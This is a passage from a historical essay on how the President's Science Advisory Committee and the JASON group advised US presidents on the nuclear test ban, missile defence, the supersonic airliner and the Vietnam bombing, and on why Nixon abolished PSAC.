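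On August 22, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Treaty negotiations began on October 31, and all three countries rushed to complete final tests before the moratorium began.

### New seismic data and the concealment argument

Some of those final tests weakened the case for a treaty. In the October series, Hardtack II, the United States exploded several bombs underground in Nevada, and the readings suggested that the Geneva system would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons instead of five. Secretary of State Dulles wanted to keep the new data from the public and let the Soviets take the blame if the talks failed. Although PSAC had recommended the ban, it published a statement on the findings through the White House on January 5, 1959.

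Two further panels identified ways to hide nuclear tests, which made a ban harder to verify. One, on seismic detection, thought that better equipment could largely restore the detection system's original power, but found that a country trying to cheat could cut the signal from an underground explosion by a factor of ten or more. One method was to set off the bomb in a very large cavity, where the surrounding rock would take much less of the shock. If the signal is proportional to the size of the explosion, a tenfold cut would make a 200-kiloton test look like one of 20 kilotons. The other panel found that tests in outer space were feasible. Both stressed that hiding a test would be very expensive.

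In March 1959, Killian gave Eisenhower his own view in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, writing that nobody could yet give a firm estimate of how well the monitoring system would detect underground tests. He argued that no such system would be perfect and that the government should judge a system by whether it made cheating costly and uncertain. Because the Soviets would not accept adequate inspection, he suggested settling for a ban on atmospheric tests, which would need few or no inspectors, and extending it later.

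Burr and Montford write that the Americans turned out to be wrong in claiming that the first Geneva estimate had badly understated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes. By then, the claim had already wasted time and damaged goodwill. The Soviets treated the new data as an excuse for leaving the talks, and a second meeting of experts, in late 1959, ended without agreement.

In January 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, proposed banning only tests that produced a seismic signal above a set threshold, while the United States and the Soviet Union did joint research to lower it. The American delegation presented the idea, and in March the Soviets agreed to discuss it, with the threshold at magnitude 4.75. They also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests, and the two sides disagreed about its terms. On May 1 the Soviets shot down a U-2, the plane that Eisenhower's scientific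 advisers had helped to create, and the summit that might have settled the matter collapsed.

### The treaty of 1963 and the four-step test

Kennedy inherited the negotiations and many of the same experts. In early 1961, Fisk chaired another technical panel for him that included Bethe and several weapons specialists (Fisk, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). The Soviet Union ended the moratorium that September, and the Soviets and Americans together carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The United States gradually cut its demand for yearly inspections from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three.

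The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963, avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, but not underground. It greatly reduced fallout but let the arms race continue through underground testing. In 1995, scientific advisers were still considering whether the United States could safely stop testing altogether.

The test of influence has a different result at each stage. For the moratorium, the first three steps are easy to establish. Eisenhower liked the idea of a halt but had thought it too abrupt a change in October 1957; PSAC recommended one in April 1958; he offered one in August. The link between the advice and the decision is harder to establish. The best evidence is the record of an April 26 meeting, enclosed with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958). Dulles began his review of nuclear testing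 with PSAC's conclusion and set it against the opposition of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. Killian then answered their representatives directly. When Strauss said that anti-missile warheads would produce dangerous fallout unless further tests made them cleaner, Killian replied that PSAC had studied the question and found that fallout would not reach the danger point even if all of them were fired.

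But the same record also supports a rival explanation. Dulles worried chiefly about foreign opinion, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He and Eisenhower discussed the pressure from abroad again in July, and Eisenhower expected to have to take "a political decision soon", according to a note by Greene (1958) in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*.

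Eisenhower and Kennedy probably had their own reasons for wanting to halt nuclear testing, but the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) gave them an answer to the claim that a halt would be militarily reckless. Until then, that claim had come from officials whose technical judgment Eisenhower had been unwilling to overrule. The Geneva experts then showed that there was something to negotiate about. Without the scientists, Eisenhower might well have made the same offer later, or tied it to other disarmament measures.

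Kistiakowsky's threshold plan passes the test more clearly, since he proposed it and American negotiators then presented it, though as a full-time White House official he was hardly an outsider. Killian's idea of an atmospheric ban does worse than it first appears to, because John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, had argued for one in January 1959, two months before Killian's memorandum. The United States offered versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and it became a treaty in 1963, when Khrushchev stopped rejecting it.

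The advisers never got the comprehensive ban they had recommended. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary and one of Dulles's political advisers, had foreseen the obstacle. At the April 1958 meeting, he predicted that the Soviets would never accept adequate inspection and that the talks would turn into an argument about how much inspection was enough. PSAC's panels could not determine what Khrushchev would permit by studying what instruments could detect.

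### Beyond the test ban

In May 1959 PSAC's executive officer, David Beckler, drew up a secret list of its major actions since November 1957. The list had 37 entries, only about a fifth of which concerned nuclear tests (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). Panels had also worked on submarine detection, early warning of missile attack, germ warfare, computers, science teaching and the Voice of America's transmitters.

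Beckler recorded the committee's recommendations more fully than what came of them, so his list shows the range of its advice better than its influence. Some of the advice matched later policy. A panel proposed a civilian space agency built on an existing aeronautics body, and NASA opened on that basis in October 1958. Eisenhower approved a large electron accelerator at Stanford that another panel had endorsed. But the missile panel advised keeping the Thor missile and ending its rival, Jupiter, and the government deployed both. In February 1958 a panel agreed with earlier reviews that nobody could yet build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements, but the programme continued until Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

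Kennedy overrode similar scepticism when he decided to send astronauts to the Moon. In December 1960 a PSAC panel had estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, and found that science alone could not justify sending people into space. Jerome Wiesner, a PSAC member who became Kennedy's science adviser, urged him in January 1961 to put less emphasis on manned flight. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Eight days later Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson whether there was a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He announced the Moon goal on May 25. His main aim was to beat the Soviet Union, so he could reject his advisers' recommendation without disagreeing with them about the science.

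The 1963 pesticide report fared better, partly because Kennedy agreed with it and partly because he published it. The panel credited Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* with making the public aware that pesticides were toxic, at a time when chemical companies were attacking her as an alarmist. A Senate subcommittee opened hearings on pesticides the day after the report appeared. Senators could question the Agriculture Department about the report's findings, which they could not have done if it had been a secret memorandum to the president.

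### Why the president listened

The prestige that physicists had won with radar and the atomic bomb surely helped PSAC, but prestige alone cannot explain much of its influence. Oppenheimer's committee had at least as much prestige in 1949, and its advice was rejected. Public alarm after Sputnik explains when PSAC was created better than it explains why the committee had influence. Eisenhower had acted on Killian's study of surprise attack two years before the launch, and the alarm helped Teller argue for more weapons at least as much as it helped Rabi argue for restraint.

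Access to the president made a larger difference. Several of the same scientists had earlier sat on the committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization, with much less effect. Once Killian worked in the White House, he could challenge Strauss in front of the secretary of state and write to Eisenhower without clearing his views with other departments. Still, Wiesner did not talk Kennedy out of the Moon landing, even though the two were close.

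The strongest explanation is that Eisenhower wanted a counterweight to the armed services, whose claims about what they needed he distrusted. PSAC could tell him, with authority, that a weapon would not work or that the country could do without it. Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* calls this outlook technological skepticism. Killian recalled that Eisenhower, near the end of his life, described his scientists as one of the few groups in Washington that seemed to be there "to help the country and not to help themselves".

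Eisenhower had picked the scientists whose outlook was closer to his own, and on the test ban they told him that something he already wanted was safe. They showed professional independence when they published the seismic data that hurt their case, but they were much more independent of the Pentagon than of the president. Their influence lasted only as long as a president wanted a second opinion on his own government's plans. Richard Nixon did not want one, and he abolished the committee in 1973.

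## Missile defence and the supersonic airliner: advice withheld and a committee abolished

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) gave four presidents much the same advice, that no available missile defence system would work well enough to be worth building. Eisenhower and Kennedy followed the advice. Johnson followed it at first and then overrode it, and Nixon's officials did not ask for it until after he had announced his decision.

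The antiballistic missile, or ABM, was an interceptor that would use a nuclear explosion to destroy an incoming warhead. In *Advising or Legitimizing*, Primack and von Hippel trace the argument over it to November 1957, when the Army proposed building a system in three years for $6.7 billion. The Air Force cast doubt on the Army's system and soon announced its own. After consulting PSAC, Eisenhower decided against deployment because the technology was inadequate.

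Kennedy is a better test of the advisers' influence because he had publicly taken the opposite position. In October 1960 he attacked Eisenhower's administration for failing to deploy an ABM. After the election his science advisers quickly convinced him that the technology still wasn't ready, and he refused to deploy it despite pressure from his generals. He may not have believed what he said in the campaign, but reversing his position in office was politically risky, and the scientists gave him a reason to do it.

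### Why the advisers expected missile defence to fail

Their main objection was that an attacker could easily get past the defence. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a decoy balloon travels alongside a real warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. If each attacking missile released one warhead and nine convincing decoys, eleven missiles would present 110 targets, more than a defender with 100 interceptors could shoot at.

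An attacker could also put several real warheads on each missile. The Defense Department was developing multiple warheads so that American missiles could overwhelm any Soviet defence, and the advisers pointed out that the Soviets could do the same.

The physicist Marvin Goldberger told senators in 1970 that even China, which had far fewer weapons, could get past a small system. He said the Chinese would design their missiles after the American system was in place, when they would know precisely how it worked. They could add decoys or go around the defence, for instance by attacking Hawaii or sending bombs by ship.

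The advisers also had a strategic objection. If the Soviets feared that an American defence might work, they would probably build more missiles to defeat it, and both countries would spend a great deal without becoming safer.

### Johnson's decision in 1967

In late 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed a missile defence system against China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb the year before. Johnson sided with his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and refused. He was already struggling to pay for the Vietnam War, and the programme would have cost $20 billion. Pressure grew in November 1966, when McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union was deploying its own missile defence. Leaks from the Pentagon described a second, larger Soviet system, which turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

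In 1967 McNamara made a last attempt to stop the deployment of missile defence. He invited seven men to the White House, everyone who had served as the president's science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, a civilian post that Eisenhower had created on PSAC's advice. They included Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York. All except John Foster, then the research director, told Johnson why they opposed deployment.

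The advisers spoke to President Johnson in person, and Defense Secretary McNamara agreed with them, but they could not solve Johnson's political problem. On September 14 Richard Nixon, preparing to run for president, promised to make the lack of a missile defence an election issue, just as Kennedy had used a supposed "missile gap" against the Republicans. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system against China, which became known as Sentinel and which Primack and von Hippel call "a Republican-oriented system".

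McNamara spent much of the announcement arguing against a heavier system to stop a Soviet attack. He named the seven men and said they had unanimously recommended against one. He left out that six of them had also opposed the light system he was announcing, so naming them hid their disagreement with the decision. He had agreed with the advisers himself but lost the argument. Their advice may have helped keep the system small, although cost would also explain that.

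Some of the advisers then took the argument to the public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article on missile defence in *Scientific American*, drawing on work they had done for a PSAC panel. The article was based on a talk that needed Pentagon clearance. According to *The Advisor's Dilemma*, also by Primack and von Hippel, Bethe recalled spending ten days on the telephone urging officials to approve the talk, and Foster gave up a Saturday golf date to clear it himself.

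The argument that did more to rouse the public came from scientists in the Chicago area, who warned that an interceptor's nuclear warhead might explode by accident near the city it was defending. Most experts thought this a minor risk, as von Hippel and Primack acknowledged in *Public Interest Science* (1972), but the warning made missile defence a local issue.

### The airport meeting and the O'Neill report

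On March 14, 1969, Nixon, now president, announced a modified version called Safeguard. It used much the same equipment but put the sites away from cities, and its main purpose was to protect American missile bases from a Soviet surprise attack.

The year before, the Senate Armed Services Committee had held hearings on the ABM without calling any opponents. This time a subcommittee of the Foreign Relations Committee, under Albert Gore of Tennessee, heard Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York argue against deployment. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the full committee, asked Defense Secretary Melvin Laird to name independent scientists who supported it. Laird named eight, and Gore invited four. One declined, writing that his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified".

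The other three backed Safeguard but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Edward Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted it as a step towards defending the whole population against a Soviet attack, a goal Nixon had ruled out. The third, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, would accept only a very limited deployment and thought research could soon produce something much better. Gore told him his conclusion was very similar to that of Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, who had just testified against the system.

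Almost all of MacDonald's fellow members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) thought deploying the Safeguard missile defence system was senseless, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. It apparently waived this rule for MacDonald, the one member who would give Safeguard some support.

On March 26 the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, described the two-month review he had directed before Nixon's decision and said he had also talked to scientists outside the Pentagon. When Fulbright asked who they were, Packard could remember only one, Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed Stanford's linear accelerator and had once chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky testified two days later that he had not advised anyone in the government on the decision. He and Packard had met by accident at an airport several weeks earlier and talked for about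 half an hour. In his testimony, Panofsky also explained at length why he thought the deployment unwise.

Packard hadn't claimed that Panofsky supported Safeguard, but he had offered a chance conversation as evidence of outside review. He also promised the senators a list of the other scientists he had consulted. The list included the members of PSAC and of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's own senior advisory panel. The answers to Fulbright's written questions about the list showed that officials had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced the decision and had not consulted the Defense Science Board at all during the review.

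Later in 1969 the Senate approved money for the first two sites only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Congress had never before seriously challenged an administration over a major high-technology programme. The former advisers had helped to make the vote this close on a project that had received almost no scrutiny.

The administration asked for more sites in 1970, and this time Foster presented the case. When Fulbright reminded him how many scientists opposed Safeguard, Foster replied that he had assembled his own committee, with more opponents than supporters. He said he had told its members to put politics aside and had asked them whether the equipment would do the job the Defense Department wanted done. According to Foster, they reported that it would.

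The committee's chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, was president of a research institute that worked on the ABM under contract. Its members included the physicists Goldberger and Sidney Drell, who had each chaired PSAC's strategic weapons panel after Panofsky. Both wrote to Gore that Foster had misrepresented the report. They then testified, and Goldberger called Safeguard "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense from any direction.

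The Defense Department released the O'Neill report on July 24, 1970. The group believed that a more cost-effective system was possible for its main task, protecting missile bases. It reported no consensus on defending the population against China, and it hardly discussed a third task, stopping an accidental launch. The report didn't reject Safeguard outright, and Drell and Goldberger were much harsher in person. But Foster had turned a finding that something better was possible into an assurance that the existing plan would work. The senators couldn't check his description against the report, which was still secret at the time, so they needed members of the committee who were willing to contradict him.

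In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Each could have two sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect its missiles, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Iron Triangle*. Peace Magazine's obituary *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says that public opposition to nuclear interceptors in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate. This probably overstates the protesters' influence. Nixon had moved the sites away from the cities three years earlier, the Soviet Union had to want a treaty as well, and a system already under construction gave American negotiators something to trade. Still, the treaty ruled out the heavy, nationwide defences that the advisers had warned against since the 1960s.

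### The supersonic airliner

The supersonic transport, or SST, was to be a government-funded airliner that flew faster than sound. Kennedy approved it in 1963, largely because Britain and France were developing Concorde. The institute that supplied his market estimates had found no economic justification for the project. Kennedy told Congress that three dangers might be grounds for redirecting or ending it: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and too much public disturbance from sonic booms. In *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel argue that all three had materialised by 1969.

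When an aircraft flies faster than sound, people along a strip tens of miles wide hear its shock wave as an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. Only 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate them, and more than 15,000 people complained. The booms raised the air pressure by an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot, less than the limit of 1.5 that Kennedy's proposal had set for cruising. By 1969 the planned aircraft weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target, and its expected boom had grown to 2 pounds per square foot.

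Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner. A committee of senior officials ran one. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, set up a panel of outside experts under Garwin, a PSAC member, to carry out the other independently. Both reviews were unfavourable. One of the officials' working groups reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. Garwin's panel recommended terminating the contracts and withdrawing government support. On September 23, 1969, Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the airliner so that the United States would continue to lead the world in air transport.

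The officials' review became public that autumn, after Representative Henry Reuss pressed for it, but the White House still withheld the Garwin report. In April 1970 DuBridge told Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the SST, although the report recommended cancelling the programme. DuBridge himself had written in March 1969 that it seemed best to avoid the aircraft's environmental problems, but after Nixon's decision he wrote that he now shared the president's faith in American industry. He told another member of the House that he was "a soldier".

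William Magruder, who ran the SST programme, told Congress that there was no evidence the aircraft would significantly harm the environment, and that this was the considered opinion of the scientists who had advised the government. Von Hippel and Primack compared his statement with the officials' review, which contradicted it on sonic booms and airport noise and called for more research on the upper atmosphere.

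Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge publicly mentioned the secret report. He criticised the SST in his own name and relied on public sources. His most quoted point was that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The SST's engines would register 125 on a scale of perceived noise, compared with a limit of 108 for ordinary jets. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 10 means about ten times the sound power and a difference of 17 means about 50 times.

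In 1970 the House approved the SST's funding by 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41, and in March 1971 both houses ended the project, on which the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

Garwin's experience inside the government helped draw attention to his views, but many others contributed to the campaign. Primack and von Hippel suggest that its most effective scientist was William Shurcliff, a physicist who worked in his spare time and used only public information. His Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom had been sending out press releases and maps since 1967. Russell Train, an administration official, testified about airport noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. MacDonald, who had supported Safeguard the year before, accompanied him. Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more pressing uses for the money, and expert testimony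 that the aircraft was premature and barely economic settled the decision.

Two environmentalists had meanwhile sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, as the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not yet exist. A district court dismissed the suit because it considered the report a presidential document. On April 13, 1971, an appeals court reversed the dismissal. Chief Judge Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, reasoned that the White House's Office of Science and Technology had its own job of evaluating federal programmes, so its records fell under the act. The court sent the case back without ordering the report's release, with guidance that officials could withhold advice and recommendations but generally not factual information.

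The government released the report that August, which made the rest of the case moot (ELR, *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*, 1971). Congress had cancelled the SST five months earlier, so the White House had kept the panel's recommendation secret until it could no longer affect the debate.

### Why Nixon abolished the committee

PSAC met for the last time in the autumn of 1972, to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. *Tumult*, a chapter of Stever's memoirs (2002), describes how he arrived late and met the members on their way out, and the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired."

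On January 26, 1973, Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the Office of Science and Technology. Many of its functions went to the National Science Foundation, a research funding agency that Guyford Stever directed. Its military responsibilities went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. PSAC had checked the Defense Department's claims for Eisenhower, and the department now took over part of that job.

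William Baker, the president of Bell Laboratories and a supporter of Nixon, gave the official explanation. He said the science office had been so successful that government agencies now had the skill to coordinate their own research. The Federation of American Scientists replied that Nixon was reacting to PSAC's habit of "calling the shots as they see them". AIP's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973) reported both views. Baker's explanation makes some sense for research budgets, but it doesn't explain why the president would no longer need anyone to question what the agencies told him.

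Edward David, who replaced DuBridge in 1970, saw the hostility first-hand. David (2005), in *Advice for President Richard Nixon*, recalled that Garwin's testimony "infuriated the White House staff", who already regarded DuBridge as a representative of troublesome academics. When David planned to keep inviting former science advisers to PSAC meetings, the Nixon aide Pat Buchanan came to his office to denounce the idea on political grounds, and John Ehrlichman, another senior aide, agreed with Buchanan. David was speaking 35 years later and wrongly remembered the SST losing in the Senate by one vote, but he had no obvious reason to invent the quarrel.

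Stever agrees that public dissent over the ABM and the SST was an immediate cause of PSAC's abolition, but he considers that explanation alone too simple. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council's staff grew and took over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. The science advisers were left with more work on subjects such as pollution and food, which had fewer clear answers and more complicated politics. Other White House offices then claimed parts of that work. The Vietnam War added to the distrust, and Johnson's political staff had begun to lose confidence in the scientists before Nixon took office.

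The timing supports Stever's more complicated account. Nixon kept the committee for more than two years after Garwin testified, and his 1973 plan also abolished two other White House offices. Growing staffs elsewhere had probably made PSAC easy to do without, while its members' public dissent made Nixon's aides want to be rid of it. Nixon's own motive has to be inferred, and Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, wrote only that his SST report "may have contributed" to the abolition.

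### Keeping quiet, resigning or speaking out

An adviser who sees officials misleading the public can keep quiet, resign or speak out. Most of the advisers in these disputes kept quiet. Primack and von Hippel found that advisers directly contradicted officials only after those officials had misrepresented them by name, as happened to Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger.

Advisers can have respectable reasons for staying silent. In the lawsuit over the Garwin report, Judge Wilkey agreed that the lower court should reconsider the case but also defended confidential advice. He wrote that officials need frank advice in private, and that the president, not his advisers, has to answer to the public for the decision. Many advisers compared themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality.

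Garwin used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He said he felt like a lawyer with many clients, and could advise both Congress and the president as long as he did not tell either what he had learned from the other. *The Advisor's Dilemma* argues more bluntly that an adviser's first loyalty is to the country, and that a president who monopolises expert advice is treating Congress and the public as opponents. Wilkey's point about candour still holds, but it applies more to opinions than to facts. The appeals court had already drawn roughly that distinction, and the White House could have followed it by publishing the SST's noise figures while keeping the panel's recommendation private.

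Resignation protects an adviser's conscience but may do little else. One leader of a secret 1966 study argued that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective, but the bombing continued, and he gave up all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel. When an adviser leaves without explaining why, the government loses an internal critic and the public does not learn of the adviser's objections.

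Advisers could speak out without leaking secrets. Bethe and Garwin got their article cleared, and Garwin's testimony relied on public sources. Kenneth Pitzer, a chemist, chaired a PSAC panel that warned in November 1968 that large underground nuclear tests in the Aleutian Islands might set off earthquakes and tidal waves. The government withheld the report for a year, but Pitzer got the science adviser's permission to state his personal views.

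Critics could still face attack from within their profession. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America condemned the testimony of several scientists who had opposed Safeguard. Its guidelines told analysts to report a study only to the sponsor unless they had permission to share it with others. Von Hippel and Primack thought the society had based a sweeping condemnation on a very narrow technical issue.

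They also took a side in this argument, urging more scientists to go public. They wrote that they knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded fear. But public warnings can get important details wrong. Train had emphasised water vapour in his testimony on the SST, but by 1974 it looked less worrying than he had suggested, and nitrogen oxides looked worse.

The most practical argument for silence is that an adviser whose public dissent embarrasses the president will lose private access to him and may be replaced by someone more compliant. The abolition of PSAC seems to confirm this, as does Buchanan's objection to former advisers, several of whom had testified against Safeguard.

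But private access to the president had already stopped mattering. Johnson rejected the advice of six eminent advisers in 1967, before any of them had raised the Sentinel decision with Congress. In 1969 Nixon's officials finished their review of Safeguard without consulting PSAC, and Nixon made it known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments. Advisers who stayed loyal didn't keep much influence either. DuBridge defended the president's decision on the SST and was out of his job by September 1970. David publicly campaigned for the aircraft, but Nixon appointed a separate technology adviser and diluted David's authority, according to *Edward E. David Jr., Who Elevated Science Under Nixon, Dies at 92*.

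This reply is convincing for missile defence and the SST, where the president had committed himself in public, but it is too sweeping for the rest of the committee's work. With PSAC's help, David argued against cancelling the last two Moon landings, Apollo 16 and 17, and both flew. He told Nixon that the government had bought everything for them except the fuel. Political aides feared an accident just before the 1972 election, so David suggested moving Apollo 17 to December.

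The dissenters kept some access to the administration. Garwin and Drell had both contradicted it before Congress in 1970, but it still wanted their help on spy satellites. In August 1971 they gave Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, a secret briefing on a proposed satellite that would transmit its pictures by radio instead of dropping film to Earth. David opposed their recommendation, but the next month Kissinger approved the satellite and cancelled its rival. The administration punished PSAC as a whole more heavily, including members who had kept their objections private.

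## JASON: scientists who choose their own members

JASON is a group of academic scientists that has advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. Its members elect one another, and no official appoints them. Several also served on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Nixon could abolish because it belonged to the White House. JASON has outlived PSAC by more than fifty years, although Pentagon offices have twice cut off its support.

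JASON began in the summer of 1960, when the Defense Department paid a group of physicists to work on Cold War problems, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of the founders, named it after the hero of Greek myth. It now has about 70 members from many scientific fields.

### How the group works

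Most members are university professors with security clearances. They work together for several weeks each summer, in recent decades in San Diego, and spend the rest of the year in their ordinary jobs. Agencies propose questions and send officials to brief the group. Members can decline a question, and those who accept it write the report themselves.

JASON's money comes through MITRE, a nonprofit research company that has a framework contract with the Pentagon to manage the group. The contract buys no studies by itself, but any government agency can order one under it, as an official explained to Aftergood (2019) in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Agencies ordered about 15 studies a year in the late 2010s, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. The whole programme cost an average of $6.6 million a year between 2014 and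 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*.

JASON's main protection is that it elects its own members. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) observed in 2020 that nobody could skew a JASON study by appointing political allies, as the Trump administration had recently done with the Defense Business Board. JASON also has many customers, so it can survive if one displeased agency stops ordering studies. But all the orders depend on the framework contract, and if the Pentagon office responsible for it lets it expire, every other agency loses its way of hiring JASON.

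JASON also has little control over publication. The agency that pays for a study owns it, and most of the reports are classified or otherwise restricted. Agencies can withhold even unclassified reports. The Agriculture Department refused to release a 2016 study on evaluating crop production, arguing that the law protects advice given to officials while they are still deciding.

JASON's secrecy makes it hard to judge from outside. The journalist Ann Finkbeiner interviewed 36 members, about half the total, for her 2006 history of the group. In its notice of the book, the Federation of American Scientists said that JASON did not publicise its membership, that its meetings were closed and that its impact was hard to assess.

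Another drawback of self-selection is that scientists may choose colleagues who think as they do, and nobody outside the group can stop them. JASON does not operate under the balance rule of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Its members are independent of the government but not necessarily representative of anyone else.

### The bombing of North Vietnam and the sensor barrier

In early 1966 four scientists, including the former presidential advisers George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, offered to organise a summer study of technical aspects of the Vietnam War. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted in April. He asked the group to examine, among other things, a "fence" across the trails that North Vietnam used to send men and supplies south.

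The idea for the fence came from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, rather than from the scientists. He had proposed it in January as a way to stop the supplies without bombing North Vietnam, and one of McNamara's aides had passed on a lightly edited version. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, traces the proposal from Fisher's memo to McNamara. The department ran the study through JASON, then managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research body. Sixty-seven people took part, including scientists from outside JASON and 20 of the institute's staff. They began with ten days of briefings from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House.

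At the end of August they reported that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth bombing, and most of the weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. The forces in the South needed so few outside supplies that moving them took only a small part of the transport network's capacity. Bombing had done about $86 million of damage by mid-July 1966, while North Vietnam's allies had given it an estimated $250 million to $400 million in aid in 1965 alone.

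The scientists doubted that heavier bombing would do better. They also found that analysts had tabulated the damage in the North and followed the fighting in the South, but had not shown how one affected the other. Officials therefore had no firm basis for deciding whether any amount of bombing would achieve their aims.

As an alternative, the group designed a barrier that aircraft would lay and maintain across the trails in Laos and near the border between North and South Vietnam. Small mines would cover the footpaths, and acoustic sensors would detect mines going off or trucks passing. Patrol aircraft would monitor the sensors around the clock and direct other planes to drop cluster bombs. Each month, the plan would require about 20 million mines, 10,000 bomb clusters and 1,600 sensors. It would cost about $800 million a year.

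The barrier's designers said they expected the North Vietnamese to learn to sweep the mines and deceive the sensors, so the United States would have to keep improving the system. They also acknowledged that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working, because nobody had good figures for the traffic it was supposed to stop.

McNamara heard the results on August 30 and flew to Massachusetts a week later to discuss them in more detail. On September 15 he put a general in charge of building the barrier, even though the American commander in the Pacific had called it impracticable two days earlier. In October he advised President Johnson to build it and to stop increasing the bombing. In November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs they could not have the extra fighter squadrons and attack sorties they wanted for 1967.

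According to the same history, the reports had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. Much of their analysis reappeared in his October memorandum. Most secret panels leave weaker evidence of their influence, but McNamara already had doubts. A campaign against North Vietnam's fuel stores had failed that summer, and he had seen the results before the scientists reported. Their study probably turned his disappointment into a case he could put to the president. Their influence on his decision to build the barrier is harder to separate from his own enthusiasm, because he had suggested the barrier to them.

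Johnson limited the bombing, but the main campaign continued until 1968. A second JASON study, in 1967, found that the flow of men and supplies to the South had greatly increased since the raids began, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972). The Air Force began operating the sensor system in Laos in late 1967, so McNamara had added the barrier to the bombing it was meant to replace.

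### The charge of complicity

The Pentagon Papers, leaked in 1971, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. In June 1972 young French scientists chased Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and JASON member, out of the Collège de France in Paris when he would not discuss his Pentagon work. "I am not free to answer," he told them. That September about 300 people at a physics meeting in Trieste denounced five members as war criminals. Eugene Wigner, the only one to reply, said he was flattered.

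Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, recorded these protests in a study of JASON that also drew on interviews with its members. The group argued that the Pentagon had expanded the barrier into an "automated battlefield", which made the war easier to prolong because the United States could keep devastating Indochina with fewer American casualties. The critics also objected to the secrecy, because neither colleagues nor the public could ask these prestigious professors how they were helping to fight the war.

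About 60 scientists, almost everyone at an Italian summer school, signed a statement against colleagues who had taken part in the war. Many American physicists were less willing to condemn them. When critics circulated the statement at a conference in the United States, 21 of more than 700 people signed it.

The barrier's defenders could answer that its purpose was to end the bombing of the North, and the record supports them. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, opposed stopping the bombing and apparently feared that the barrier was mainly a way to justify doing so. But the scientists had specified the mines and cluster bombs themselves, and they could not make the government give up one weapon in return for another. They share responsibility for the barrier's design, even though they proposed it with good intentions.

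Members viewed the war differently. According to Steven Weinberg in *What is JASON?*, some saw a purely military problem that their expertise might help solve, while others saw a nasty business best ended by winning. Weinberg was one of the five scientists accused in Trieste. He had also helped write a report whose title made JASON look worse than anything in the Pentagon Papers did, but he could not discuss its contents.

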